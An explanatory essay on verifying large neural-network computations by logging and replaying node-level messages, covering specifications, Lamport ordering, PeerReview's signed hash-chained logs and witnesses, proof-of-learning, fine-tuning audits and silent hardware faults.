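# Checking a large neural network against its node-level specification by logging its messages

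## Nodes, messages and specifications

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units. Each unit takes in numbers, combines them by a formula whose coefficients (the weights) come from training, and passes the result on. The largest networks do not fit on one chip, so their operators spread them over many accelerators, which are processors such as GPUs that do this arithmetic quickly. The accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of distributed training, cites a figure of more than 10,000 GPUs for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

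If somebody records the messages that each part of a network receives and sends, somebody else can recompute the part's output from its recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. Some people want this check to hold an operator to its claims about a network, some want it to find broken hardware or software, and some hope it will help explain how the network arrives at its answers. The vocabulary is the same in each case, and a three-unit network is enough to introduce it.

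The inputs are x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. Node A computes ReLU(x1 + x2) and sends 3. ReLU, the rectified linear function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Node B computes ReLU(2·x1 − x2) and sends 0. Node C receives both values, computes A + 5·B, and outputs 3.

A *node* is the unit whose behaviour is being examined. A *message* is any value that one node passes to another, here the 3 and the 0. A *node-level specification* is a rule that gives a node's next state and outgoing messages from its present state and incoming messages: f(s, m) = (s′, m′). The state s is whatever the node carries over from one step to the next. B's state, for example, is its pair of coefficients, 2 and −1.

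Now suppose B sends 1 when it should send 0. C then outputs 3 + 5·1 = 8 instead of 3, even though it applied its rule correctly to the inputs it received. If a checker recomputes each node from that node's own inputs, A and C pass and only B fails. Comparing only the final outputs would show that there was an error but not where it occurred.

### Neurons, tensor operations, accelerators

These definitions don't fix the size of a node. In a spiking neural network, which imitates the pulses of biological nerve cells, the natural node is a single neuron and the message is a spike. The standard textbook unit, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has one state variable, a voltage that drains away over time and rises with incoming spikes. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and resets. In *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation*, Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues (2023)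 wrote rules like this as continuous-time equations in a shared format, partly to provide a reference model for comparing implementations. They ran one such neuron with the same input spikes on every platform that supported it. All the platforms produced the same number of output spikes, but on Intel's Loihi 2 chip and its simulator, Lava, each spike came one time step late because both test the threshold before adding the new input to the voltage.

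That is a fault only if the specification includes the order of the steps. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (Li, 2026) includes it and gives an example of why. A connection has a weight that starts at 1 and grows by 1 every millisecond. A variable is set to that weight, and a group of neurons adds up the variable over time. In the specified order, the running total is 0, 1, 3, 6 over four time steps. If an optimiser keeps the same equations but postpones setting the variable until the end of the run, on the assumption that only its final value matters, the total is 0, 0, 0, 0.

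Language models and most other networks in use come as graphs of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers, so a node can be a single operation. ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, is a common format for such graphs and specifies each operation separately. It defines rectification, which it calls *Relu*, as y = max(0, x), applied to each element of the tensor. With operations as nodes, the example becomes three different nodes. The first multiplies (1, 2) by a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, −1) and sends (3, 0). The second applies *Relu* and also sends (3, 0). The third weights the two elements by 1 and 5, adds them, and outputs 3.

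At the largest scale the node is a whole accelerator. Its state is the weights in its memory together with, during training, the running averages that the training procedure keeps. Its messages are tensors that arrive over a cable or a circuit board, and its rule is everything its program does between one message and the next, which may be thousands of tensor operations. Hardly anyone would write that rule out as a formula. (Data-centre engineers use "node" for a server that holds several accelerators, which is a different thing.)

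The choice of scale determines which errors a checker can detect. If A, B and C are all on one chip, the 3 and the 0 are just numbers in its memory, not messages. If A and B both wrongly produced 0.5, the chip would still output 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 and would pass. In *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel described the same limit in networks of separately owned machines. They concluded that detecting every wrong action would require either trusted hardware or trusted probes on each machine's inputs, outputs and internal memory. They thought neither was practical at scale, so they aimed to detect only misbehaviour that affects some other, correct machine.

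### How a network is split, and what travels

The messages between accelerators depend on how engineers divide the work. Avesani and colleagues give message sizes for the three main methods, using a small language model with 128 million weights in 12 layers that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by 768 numbers. The model processes 32 texts of 1,024 tokens at a time on eight accelerators, at two bytes per number.

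*Tensor parallelism* splits individual layers across accelerators. In the example, one accelerator takes A and another takes B. Both need the full input (1, 2). They also divide C's sum: the first computes 1·3 = 3 and the second computes 5·0 = 0. An *all-reduce* then adds these partial results and gives both accelerators the total. A layer of a language model contains two blocks of operations that engineers split in this way. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) shows one all-reduce per block in the forward pass, which computes the output, and another in the backward pass, which computes the gradients that training uses to change each weight, for a total of four per layer. In the model of Avesani and colleagues, each all-reduce covers a tensor of about 50 MB, and under their assumed timings one occurs every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Many systems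 save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them, and *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) counts six all-reduces per layer for these systems.

*Pipeline parallelism* splits a network between layers. A and B are on the first accelerator and C is on the second, so the only message in the forward pass is the vector (3, 0). Messages go point to point between neighbouring accelerators. For every batch of 32 texts, 50 MB goes forward across each boundary and 50 MB of gradients comes back. A related method, *expert parallelism*, is used for models in which a small routing component assigns each token to one or a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. *T3* (2024) describes each accelerator as hosting one expert, with inputs sent according to the routing. *Data movement limits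 to frontier model training* (2024) treats the two methods together, because in both a token's vector makes one hop whenever its next layer or expert is on another accelerator. In expert parallelism, however, the recipient of a message depends on the data, so a checker cannot list the expected messages beforehand and has to recompute the routing too.

*Data parallelism* copies the entire network and gives each copy different inputs. If a second copy of the example receives (2, 1), its A and B both send 3. If training aims to raise C's output, the gradient for C's two weights is the pair (A, B), which is (3, 0) on the first copy and (3, 3) on the second. An all-reduce gives both copies the total, (6, 3), and both change their weights identically. The full gradient is as large as the model, 256 MB in the worked case, and the accelerators exchange it once per update. Large training runs combine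 all these methods and send their messages concurrently.

An all-reduce is awkward to log because it is one operation in the plan but many messages on the network. In the simplest version, every accelerator sends its whole tensor to all the others, so with eight accelerators and a 256 MB tensor, each sends about 1.8 GB. The usual ring version cuts the tensor into eight chunks, passes them round a circle while each accelerator adds its own share, and then passes the finished chunks round again, so each accelerator sends 448 MB. A tree version adds from the leaves to a root and sends the total back down. Ring and tree move the same amount of data overall but send different partial sums, and a software library usually picks the version. Because of rounding, the total can also differ in its last digits between versions. A specification therefore either names the version, so that a checker can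 test each partial sum, or treats the whole all-reduce as a single node with the rule "output the sum of the inputs", which leaves the partial sums unchecked.

### Logs, replay and a common order

A *message log* is the ordered record of what each node received and sent, along with any saved states. The idea of checking such a log also comes from research on distributed systems. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, describes every machine as a state machine and its history as a sequence of inputs and outputs. A history is valid if the state machine could have produced the history's outputs from its inputs. *Conformance* is the same relation for a node of a neural network, whose logged outputs must agree with its specification on the logged inputs.

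An auditor tests whether a node followed its specification by *replay*. In PeerReview, the auditing system that Haeberlen and colleagues built on these definitions, the auditor starts a copy of the machine's program from a saved state, feeds it the logged inputs and compares its outputs with the logged ones. The copy is a *reference implementation*, a trusted program that serves as the specification because its output is correct by definition. Using one is convenient at accelerator scale, where no other specification is likely to exist. Replay assumes *determinism*, meaning that the same inputs under the same conditions always give the same result. Without determinism, the checker has to allow some difference between the logged and replayed values, called the *tolerance*, and somebody has to decide how large it may be.

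Reference implementations differ in authority. ONNX publishes a plain Python evaluator for its operations that can return every intermediate result along with the final one, which a replay at that scale needs. Its documentation warns that the evaluator may still differ from the written specification, which takes precedence. A failed comparison against the evaluator is therefore strong evidence of a fault in the node, but not proof.

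Each node's log is ordered, but combining several logs into one order is harder because clocks on different machines disagree. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defines a relation, "happened before", without relying on clocks. An event happened before any later event in the same process, and the sending of a message happened before its receipt. If a happened before b and b happened before c, then a happened before c. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, which means that neither can have influenced the other.

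In the example, A's sending of 3 and B's sending of 0 are concurrent, and both happened before C's output. Anyone with the three logs can work this out by matching each receipt to its sending, provided that every message has its own identifier, since two zeros from B would otherwise look alike. Lamport also gave a way to number the events. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events, attaches its value to every message, and on receiving a message moves its counter past the attached value. A and B receive their inputs at 1 and send at 2. C receives A's message at 3 and B's at 4, and outputs at 5. Sorting by these numbers, with any fixed rule for ties, puts all the events in one sequence in which no effect comes before its cause. The sequence is partly arbitrary because the run determines only which events happened before which others, and B's sending could just as well be placed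 before A's.

Lamport cautioned that the choice of what to count as an event can change the order of messages. For example, a message might count as received when a computer sets a flag to announce it or when a program handles it. Accelerators raise the same problem because network cards write data directly into accelerator memory, possibly well before the operation that uses the data begins.

### From conforming nodes to a correct run

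The purpose of checking nodes one at a time is to conclude something about the whole network. Drawing that conclusion requires an argument with five premises.

1. *Inputs.* The values that enter the network from outside are the specified ones.
2. *Starting states.* Every node begins in the specified state.
3. *Delivery.* Every message that a node receives is the one that its sender sent.
4. *Completeness.* The log contains everything that the nodes sent and everything that influenced them.
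5. *Conformance.* Each node's logged outputs and state changes are the ones that its specification gives.

The last premise depends on determinism, because a rule "gives" a particular result only if it yields exactly one. Starting states include more than weights. Li divides a simulation into a definition (the groups of neurons, their update rules and the order of steps), an instance and a run. The instance includes the wiring, the random seed and any spikes in transit when the run begins.

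The argument is by induction over all the events, arranged in one sequence that respects "happened before". If every event up to some point is as the specification requires, then so is the next one. An input from outside is right by the first premise. If the next event is the receipt of a message, the sending came earlier in the sequence and was right, and by the premise of delivery the same value arrived. If a node sends something or changes its state, its starting state and everything it has received since were right, and by completeness nothing else affected it, so by conformance this event is right too. The whole run is therefore the specified run. When B sends 1, the induction stops at that event, which is how the check locates the fault.

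Lynch and Tuttle (1988) proved a general form of this in *An Introduction to Input/Output Automata*. A run of a composite system breaks down into runs of its components, and component runs that agree on their shared actions can always be combined into a run of the whole. This requires, among other conditions, that no two components control the same output and that each component starts in one of its permitted states. In their model, sending and receiving are a single simultaneous action, so a message cannot change on the way. With real cables, delivery has to be a separate premise, or the cable has to be treated as a node with the rule "deliver what was sent". Their components may also have several permitted responses to the same input, so the theorem shows that the combined run is permitted, but it is the only permitted run if the components are deterministic.

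The three-node network can output the same wrong answer through a failure of any of the five premises.

| What went wrong | Check on A | Check on B | Check on C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | passes | passes | passes | 3 |
| Inputs: (0, 8) entered in place of (1, 2) | passes | passes | passes | 8 |
| Starting states: B begins with coefficient 3 in place of 2 | passes | passes | passes | 8 |
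| Delivery: B sends 0, C receives 1 | passes | passes | passes | 8 |
| Completeness: B's coefficient changes from 2 to 3 during the run and the log omits the change | passes | fails | passes | 8 |
| Conformance: B applies its rule wrongly and sends 1 | passes | fails | passes | 8 |

In three of the five failures, every node passes. A checker can still find these failures by comparing the logged inputs and starting states with the specified ones, and B's record of what it sent with C's record of what it received. Checking that the log is complete is harder. In the fifth row, B did its arithmetic correctly but fails because the replay started from the wrong coefficient. A node that misbehaves and still passes is a worse problem for anyone who distrusts the operator. If B also sends a copy of its inputs to a machine outside the network and the log omits that message, every check passes and the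 output is a correct 3, so inspecting the log alone cannot reveal the message. One proposed remedy is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link without taking part in the computation, but it copies only what crosses that link.

### Three separate questions

Even when all five premises hold, they establish only whether the specified computation took place. This is usually what a *verifier* (the party that checks) wants to know about a *prover* (the party that runs the network and makes claims about it).

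A network can conform to its specification even if the specification is not what the designer intended. If the designer of the example wanted C to compute A − 5·B but typed a plus sign, every node would still conform to the specification as written. On the inputs (1, 2), even the output would be the intended one, because B sends 0. Replay cannot expose this mistake, since the reference implementation contains it too. Li describes the reference version of his simulator as "not an independent scientific oracle". He makes the same reservation about the hashes, short fingerprints computed from the data, that identify each part of a model. A matching hash shows that the model is unchanged, but not whether its equations are right.

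The third question is what the network computes as a whole. For positive inputs, it adds x1 and x2 when x2 is at least twice x1. Otherwise B becomes active and the output is 11·x1 − 4·x2, so (2, 1) gives 18. The log for (1, 2) shows only the first case, and someone reading it might reasonably conclude that the network always adds its inputs. Finding the second case requires studying the rules, which takes a few lines of algebra for three nodes. With 128 million weights the rules are just as explicit, but nobody can do the algebra.

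## The case for sealed message logs and replay

Suppose a verifier only wants to know whether the specified computation took place, but doesn't trust the prover, whose machines write the log. If B sent 1 and C therefore output 8, the prover can change the 1 to 0 and the 8 to 3 in B's and C's logs before handing them over, and replay will not detect the change. A log is useful against a dishonest prover only if the prover cannot edit it afterwards, keep two versions, or leave messages out.

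*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents such a log for ordinary networked computers. Its nodes are whole machines that may belong to different owners, such as file servers or the home computers that relay a video stream. The paper claims that whenever a machine breaks the rules in a way that affects a correctly working machine, the system eventually produces evidence against a faulty machine, and that it never produces such evidence against a correct one. The case for logging neural networks this way depends on how much of that claim still holds when the nodes are accelerators.

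### Sealing the log

Each node keeps one log of its inputs and outputs in the order in which they occurred, with a snapshot of its state from time to time. Entry k has a sequence number s_k, a type t_k (such as SEND or RECV) and a content c_k. It also has a hash:

h_k = H(h_{k−1} || s_k || t_k || H(c_k))

Here || joins pieces of data end to end, and H is a cryptographic hash function, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. The chain starts from a fixed public value. Since h_{k−1} is part of the input to h_k, the newest hash depends on every earlier entry. If B's first entry records the inputs (1, 2) and B later changes it to (1, 3), h_1 and every later hash change.

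The chain alone does not stop B from editing an entry and recomputing all the later hashes, so B must give other nodes signed copies of its hashes as it goes along. Haeberlen and colleagues call each signed copy an *authenticator*, written σ_B(s_k, h_k), where σ_B is a signature that only B's private key can produce and anyone can check. An authenticator is a *commitment*, which means it fixes the content of the log up to entry k without revealing it. Anyone who holds an authenticator can later demand those entries and recompute the hash. If the result differs from the signed h_k, the authenticator proves that B tampered with its log.

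Nodes exchange authenticators with every message. When B sends 0 to C, the steps are as follows.

1. B adds the entry (s_k, SEND, {C, 0}) to its log.
2. B sends C the 0, together with h_{k−1}, s_k and its signature on s_k and h_k.
3. C computes h_k from what it has received and checks the signature. If the check fails, C discards the message.
4. C adds the entry (s_l, RECV, {B, s_k, 0}) to its own log and returns an acknowledgement with h_{l−1}, s_l and its signature on s_l and h_l.
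5. B checks the acknowledgement in the same way.

B now has proof that C logged receiving the message, and C has proof that B logged sending it. C cannot claim to have received a 1, because a RECV entry needs a matching authenticator from the sender and B signed the 0. This secures the premise of delivery, which the three-node network's log without signatures left open. It also secures part of the premise of completeness, since a node cannot drop a message from its log if it exchanged that message with a correct node.

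### Forked logs, audits and silent nodes

A node could still keep two logs. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server with ten units of storage to lend. It grants eight units to one client, then grants five to another before getting the eight back. Each client receives a legal reply. If the server keeps a separate log for each client, both logs also replay correctly.

To prevent this, the system assigns every node a set of *witnesses*, other nodes that check it. The two clients forward the server's authenticators to the server's witnesses. A witness picks the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and requests all the log entries between them. These entries must form a single chain that contains the hashes in all the other authenticators, which is impossible if the log has two branches. Witnesses also search a node's log for authenticators it received from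 other nodes and send them to those nodes' witnesses, in case the node withheld them to hide another node's faults.

Each witness also periodically fetches the new entries in a node's log and replays them from a recent snapshot. If an output differs from the logged one, the witness keeps the authenticator and the relevant part of the log as evidence. Anyone with the reference implementation can repeat the replay, so nobody has to trust the witness. In their earlier position paper, Haeberlen and colleagues called such evidence a "signed confession".

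A node sends its witnesses only hashes of its outputs and snapshots, because each witness regenerates the outputs during replay and can hash them itself. For neural networks, this means the replay must be exact to the last bit, because two tensors that differ in one bit have unrelated hashes. A witness would need the full values to allow a tolerance.

A node might also ignore an audit request or fail to acknowledge a message, which looks the same from outside as a slow network. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore distinguish an *exposed* node, against which there is proof, from a *suspected* node, which has not answered. Whoever is waiting for the answer sends a challenge to the suspected node's witnesses, who forward it to the node. The challenge contains either the unacknowledged message or two of the node's own authenticators, which show that the log entries between them must exist. A correct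 node can always clear itself by answering, and other correct nodes stop communicating with it until it does. All nodes regularly collect outstanding challenges and proofs from the witnesses, so they eventually reach the same view of each faulty node.

### The guarantees and their assumptions

PeerReview's two guarantees cover only faults with visible effects. In the longer version of their paper, Haeberlen and colleagues define a message as *observable* if it "happened before" (in Lamport's sense) some event on a correct node. A node is *detectably faulty* if it sent an observable message and either its specification does not allow the history that led to that message, or that history contradicts the one behind another observable message from the same node. A node is *detectably ignorant* if it never acknowledges some message from a correct node.

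- *Completeness.* Every correct node eventually suspects each detectably ignorant node forever. If a node is detectably faulty with respect to a message, every correct node eventually exposes, or suspects forever, some faulty accomplice of that node.
- *Accuracy.* No correct node suspects another correct node forever, and no correct node ever exposes another correct node.

Accomplices are the nodes through which the effects of the bad message spread. The word "some" weakens the completeness guarantee. If B sends a wrong 1 to C, and C passes on the resulting 8 but then withholds its log from everyone, C stays under permanent suspicion but B may escape detection. The position paper accepts that a detectably faulty node "might never be detected". Replay traces a deviation to its origin if the nodes downstream hand over their logs, and otherwise leads to one of the nodes that covered it up. If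 the other nodes cut off each culprit as they find it, a finite group of faulty nodes can disturb them only for a finite time.

The design rests on six assumptions:

1. Each node's program is deterministic.
2. A message between correct nodes eventually arrives if the sender retries often enough.
3. Nobody can break the hash function.
4. Each node has a key pair tied to a unique identity, and faulty nodes cannot forge a correct node's signature.
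5. Each node has access to a reference implementation of every other node, which can save its state and start from a saved state.
6. For every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

The usual alternative is Byzantine fault tolerance, in which several replicas process each request so that the correct ones outvote the faulty ones. It needs 3f + 1 replicas to withstand f faulty machines, whereas detection needs only f + 1, because one correct auditor is enough. For f = 10, that is 31 machines instead of 11. But detection finds a fault only after it has happened, and Haeberlen and colleagues say it is not sufficient where a fault does irreversible harm, such as deleting every copy of a file or paying out cash.

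### How many witnesses a node needs

If a fraction φ of N nodes may be faulty, each node needs φN witnesses to guarantee that at least one of them is correct. With 1,000 nodes and 20% faulty, each node needs 200 witnesses, and the traffic for detecting forked logs grows with the square of the number of witnesses per node.

Accepting a small probability P_f of failure makes the system far cheaper. If the assignment is random, all ψ witnesses of a given node are faulty with probability φ^ψ. The probability that this happens to at least one of the N nodes should be no more than P_f:

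1 − (1 − φ^ψ)^N ≤ P_f

Solving for ψ and rounding up gives

ψ = ⌈ ln(1 − (1 − P_f)^{1/N}) / ln φ ⌉

For N = 1,000, φ = 0.2 and P_f = 10⁻⁶, the term (1 − 10⁻⁶)^{1/1000} is about 1 − 10⁻⁹. The numerator is therefore ln 10⁻⁹ = −20.72 and the denominator is ln 0.2 = −1.61. Their quotient is 12.9, so each node needs 13 witnesses. As a check, 0.2¹³ is about 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and multiplying by 1,000 nodes gives 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, just below P_f. Twelve witnesses would give 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high. The number of witnesses per node grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, so 10,000 nodes would need 15 each.

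A second economy concerns the authenticators that one node's witnesses forward to another's. With 13 witnesses on each side there are 13 × 13 = 169 possible transmissions, most of them redundant. Haeberlen and colleagues let each transmission go ahead only with probability

ξ = (1 − P_m^{1/ψ²}) / (1 − φ)²

where P_m is the acceptable probability of missing one instance of misbehaviour. For P_m = 10⁻⁶ this comes to about 12%, or roughly 21 transmissions instead of 169.

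The formula works only if some witnesses are independent. Even with 90% of the nodes faulty, it gives a finite number of witnesses, 197. But if one company runs every accelerator in a cluster and the verifier distrusts the company, φ is 1 and no number of witnesses inside the cluster is enough, so at least one auditor has to be outside it.

### What PeerReview cost in practice

Haeberlen and colleagues added PeerReview to a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service called ePOST, and a multicast system in which viewers relay a video stream to each other.

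In the file system, the round trip for an empty request took 78 microseconds without PeerReview and 1,624 with it. Almost all of the increase came from creating and checking signatures, since the round trip took only 144 microseconds with dummy signatures. Throughput fell to about a third when each server had two witnesses, because every server also had to replay the requests of two others. When requests came in short bursts and the servers postponed their audits to quiet periods, they could handle almost as many requests as without PeerReview.

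Traffic was the main overhead in ePOST. The experimenters replayed a day of messages from a real deployment with 25 users. With five witnesses per node, average traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Each log grew by 14.4 MB an hour, so a year's log would fit in 125 GB. The multicast logs grew by 147 MB an hour, but 135 MB of that was video, which a node could discard after a few minutes. By extrapolation, if 10% of nodes were faulty, ePOST would scale to about 130 nodes on home connections of the time with the full guarantee, and to more than 10,000 with the two probabilistic shortcuts.

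In one test, three faulty ePOST nodes held all the live copies of an object and denied that it existed. The witnesses exposed them after their first false reply, and ePOST restored the object from its archive. In a test of the multicast system, a client that refused to forward any video soon received none. A client that forwarded only when challenged still received most of the video, but it had to send more traffic than it would have by cooperating.

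Replay also found ordinary bugs in ePOST's code. Some depended on timing, so they usually appeared in the original run or the replay but not both, and the mismatch revealed them. ePOST's developers confirmed several. Finding them was useful, but it also shows how much the audit depends on the assumption of determinism. The audit had in effect flagged nodes as faulty when their owners had done nothing wrong. The accuracy guarantee did not cover those nodes because their programs did not count as correct under that first assumption.

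### What replay cannot expose

An auditor who works from messages can find only faults that affect messages. Haeberlen and colleagues mention an overheating processor, which leaves no trace in the log as long as its results are right. The auditor would also miss false inputs from outside the system. A weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale conforms to its specification if it handles the false reading properly, and detecting the error would require a second station or a satellite image. Entering (0, 8) instead of (1, 2) in the three-node network is the same kind of fault.

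Delay poses a different problem, because no length of wait proves that a client is cheating. A client that has borrowed storage and not returned it may be cheating, or its message may still be on the way. The system can keep the client under suspicion but cannot expose it.

Faulty nodes can also hide what passes between them. If a client makes a second request before returning what it borrowed, the server sees the violation. If the server colludes with the client and doesn't report it, a third machine sees only legal messages. Haeberlen and colleagues think such a fault has little practical relevance, since the faulty nodes appear correct to the correct ones. That is reasonable for a storage network, whose users care about the service they receive, but less reassuring to a verifier who wants to know what a prover's cluster does internally, because an unlogged message between two of the prover's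 machines may be what the verifier is looking for.

Finally, Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish breaking a system's rules from defeating their purpose. Suppose each user of a cooperative storage system declares how much space to contribute. If the protocol allows zero, a user who contributes nothing and stores files on everyone else's disks passes the audit. If the protocol sets a minimum, the same audit catches anyone who falls below it. Better auditing would not help in the first case; somebody has to change the specification. Likewise, if a designer typed A + 5·B but meant A − 5·B, the designer has to correct the specification, because an audit only checks whether the node follows it.

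### From servers to training runs

Jia and colleagues brought logging and replay to the training of neural networks in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The prover records intermediate versions of the weights, the data that led from each version to the next, signatures of that data, and settings such as the architecture and the optimiser. The check, as *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) formulates it, is that every logged step satisfies

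d(θ_{i+1}, g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ ε

where θ_i stands for the weights at step i, x_i for the data, g for the training rule, d for a measure of distance and ε for the tolerance. The verifier recomputes a step from the logged weights and data and accepts it if the result is close enough.

Jia and colleagues wanted their log to prove not only conformance but also that the prover had done the computation that training requires, for instance in a dispute over who owns a model. They argued that training on randomly chosen data accumulates secret information, which a forger could reproduce only by doing comparable work. But according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers constructed false proofs that took little computation to generate. One of these follow-ups, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found systemic weaknesses that nobody can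 fully repair without a better theory of optimisation. A log that passes replay is therefore poor evidence of how much work went into producing it.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, make a narrower claim and a stricter comparison. In their setting, a client pays a provider to fine-tune a language model, meaning to continue training it on the client's data. The provider uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The node is the provider's accelerator, and each training step applies its rule once: (S_{i−1}, x_i) → S_i, where x_i is a batch of data. The state S includes the trained weights, the optimiser's running averages, the random-number generator's state, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the dataset. An auditor who restored only the weights could get a different result even if the provider had run the training honestly.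 The log contains only the states and inputs of this one node, not messages between accelerators.

For every step, the provider creates a record and publishes its hash. The record contains hashes of the states before and after the step, the batch, a fingerprint of the agreed settings and a link to the previous record. It also includes the reported loss (the error that training tries to reduce), the learning rate and the size of the change in the weights. The provider saves the complete state at regular intervals and seals the whole chain when training ends. The auditor then draws steps at random. For each selected step, the auditor restores the last state saved before it, recomputes every step from there through the selected one and requires exact agreement.

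Each part of the record prevents a particular kind of cheating. When Xia and colleagues removed the fingerprint of the settings, a provider could swap the base model without detection. Without the hash of the batch, it could train on data that it had not committed to, and without the binding of saved states, it could forge the last saved state. An earlier version of their checker did not replay the interval leading up to the chosen step, and it accepted two forged records that the current version rejects. It missed them because, as with nodes B and C, a step can be correct and still start from a corrupted state.

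Xia and colleagues tested the full procedure on a model with 7 billion weights, over 100 training steps with a saved state every five. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. Ten steps were drawn at random for checking, and the first seven passed. At step 35 the provider's record gave an update size of zero, while the replay gave about 0.085, so the auditor rejected the run and stopped. By then the auditor had recomputed 34 steps, counting repeats, in about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Continuing the audit would not have caught the false loss at step 19, because none of the intervals selected for replay included that step. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught both faults.

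Sampling every step with equal probability is simple but slow to find rare faults. If one step in 200 is bad, a sample of ten has only a 5% chance of including it. Xia and colleagues therefore take most of their sample from the 15% of steps whose reported loss or update size looks most unusual. This works better for some kinds of cheating than for others. In 200-step runs of the 7-billion-weight model, that 15% included 9 of 15 steps at which they had quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

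They measured the effect on audit cost using a model of 1.5 billion weights, with samples large enough to have at least a 90% chance of including a bad step.

| Deviation in the 100-step run | Steps drawn, uniform | Steps drawn, guided | Median audit time, uniform | Median audit time, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate ×4 at five steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s |
| Learning rate ×4 at ten steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s |
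| Five skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s |

Guided sampling cut the time by 49% and 67% in the first two cases. In the third it raised the time by 38%, because none of the five skipped updates fell in the unusual group and the draws from that group were wasted. All three results depend on sample sizes that Xia and colleagues chose using their knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor would not have. A provider can also report smooth figures to keep its bad steps out of the unusual group, and the auditor then catches the provider only if it happens to replay those steps.

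Sealing, which consisted of hashing the state, publishing the commitments and saving checkpoints, added less than 1% to the time of each step. Making the computation repeatable required settings that force an accelerator to give the same bits every time, and these slowed training by 13% to 77%, depending on the model and the length of the texts. With these settings, all 2,100 steps that Xia and colleagues replayed in a separate test, on models of 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, matched exactly.

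A passed audit shows that the intervals the auditor replayed agree with the sealed records. Xia and colleagues say it does not establish that the whole training history is correct, how much computing the provider paid for, or how good the model is. Harmful data also passes if the provider commits to it openly. Xia and colleagues included such data in their simulations as a control, and the detection rate was zero, as it should be for an audit that checks only compliance with the specification as written.

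### Which assumptions hold for accelerators

PeerReview's cryptography works on any kind of data, but large tensors would shift the added work from signing to hashing. Signatures took most of the time PeerReview added because its messages were short. The small language model of Avesani and colleagues runs a 50 MB all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds, so an accelerator would have to hash about 33 GB per second to seal each tensor. Xia and colleagues avoid this by hashing the state once per training step, which lasts several seconds, and not logging the traffic within a step.

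The assumption about identity is weaker in a cluster than on the Internet. A signature identifies an accelerator only if nobody else can use its key, and an operator who holds the keys of all its accelerators can sign any message as any of them. The signature still shows that the operator vouches for the message, which is enough to hold the company responsible but not to find out which chip produced a value. Delivery is easier to monitor in a cluster. An all-reduce cannot finish until every participant has contributed, so a missing message stops the computation instead of raising a suspicion that may last for months.

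Determinism is harder to achieve. For the file system, Haeberlen and colleagues needed a 467-line patch, which among other things replaced a "random" number taken from the process ID. Elsewhere they recorded nondeterministic inputs, such as the time of each event, and fed them back in during replay. On accelerators, some of the variation comes from the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and Xia and colleagues' remedy requires the auditor to have the same type of accelerator and the same software as the provider. This also affects the assumption about a reference implementation, because the program is available but an auditor needs expensive hardware to run it.

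The last assumption, that each node has a correct witness, becomes the assumption that the client or its appointed auditor is honest. Xia and colleagues do not consider collusion between provider and auditor. The auditor must also see the saved states and the training data. Haeberlen and colleagues advised keeping any component that handles secrets out of the audited program, which was easy for an email service because the encryption could stay outside the part under audit. But every replay of a neural network has to start from its weights, which are often the secret. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing its data, could in principle replace the disclosure, but Xia and colleagues have only listed what such a proof would have to cover.

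## The case for reference runs, peer comparison and proof of the plan

An engineer who trains a model on the company's own machines worries that a chip or a piece of software will produce wrong numbers without anyone noticing. The engineer has no reason to suspect that somebody edited the log, and signatures and hash chains don't help find this kind of fault. Since nobody is trying to hide the fault, the engineer can rerun part of the computation and check the first result against the second, though this would prove little to a distrustful verifier. A complete message log is therefore seldom the most efficient way to find a faulty node. Storing every message takes a lot of space, and the engineer would still have to recompute every node to find the error.

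### Faults that raise no alarm

In *silent data corruption*, a chip returns a wrong but valid number and reports no error. Communication between chips then spreads the error and obscures its source. Suppose two accelerators share the sum in node C of the three-node network, and the second contributes 5 when it should contribute 0. After the all-reduce, both hold 8, and nothing about the 8 shows which accelerator was wrong. In training, the error enters the weights and then the saved checkpoints, so restarting from the newest checkpoint can restore the error.

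A silent framework bug has similar symptoms, but it lies in the software that distributes the work. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in the embedding table, which turns each token into a vector. When tensor parallelism split the table across several accelerators, the program computed a wrong mask and picked the wrong vectors. Training appeared normal, and the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to drift 3% from that of a correct run.

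*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) collects failure counts from studies published in 2025. One cluster of roughly 10,000 GPUs had 100 to 230 critical failures a week, and a single job on thousands of machines elsewhere had up to two faults a day. Abnormally slow machines affected 42.5% of the jobs in a five-month trace and wasted 10.4% of the GPU-hours. Finding a faulty machine by hand took over half an hour on average and sometimes days. These figures don't separate out silent corruption, the kind of failure most likely to go uncounted.

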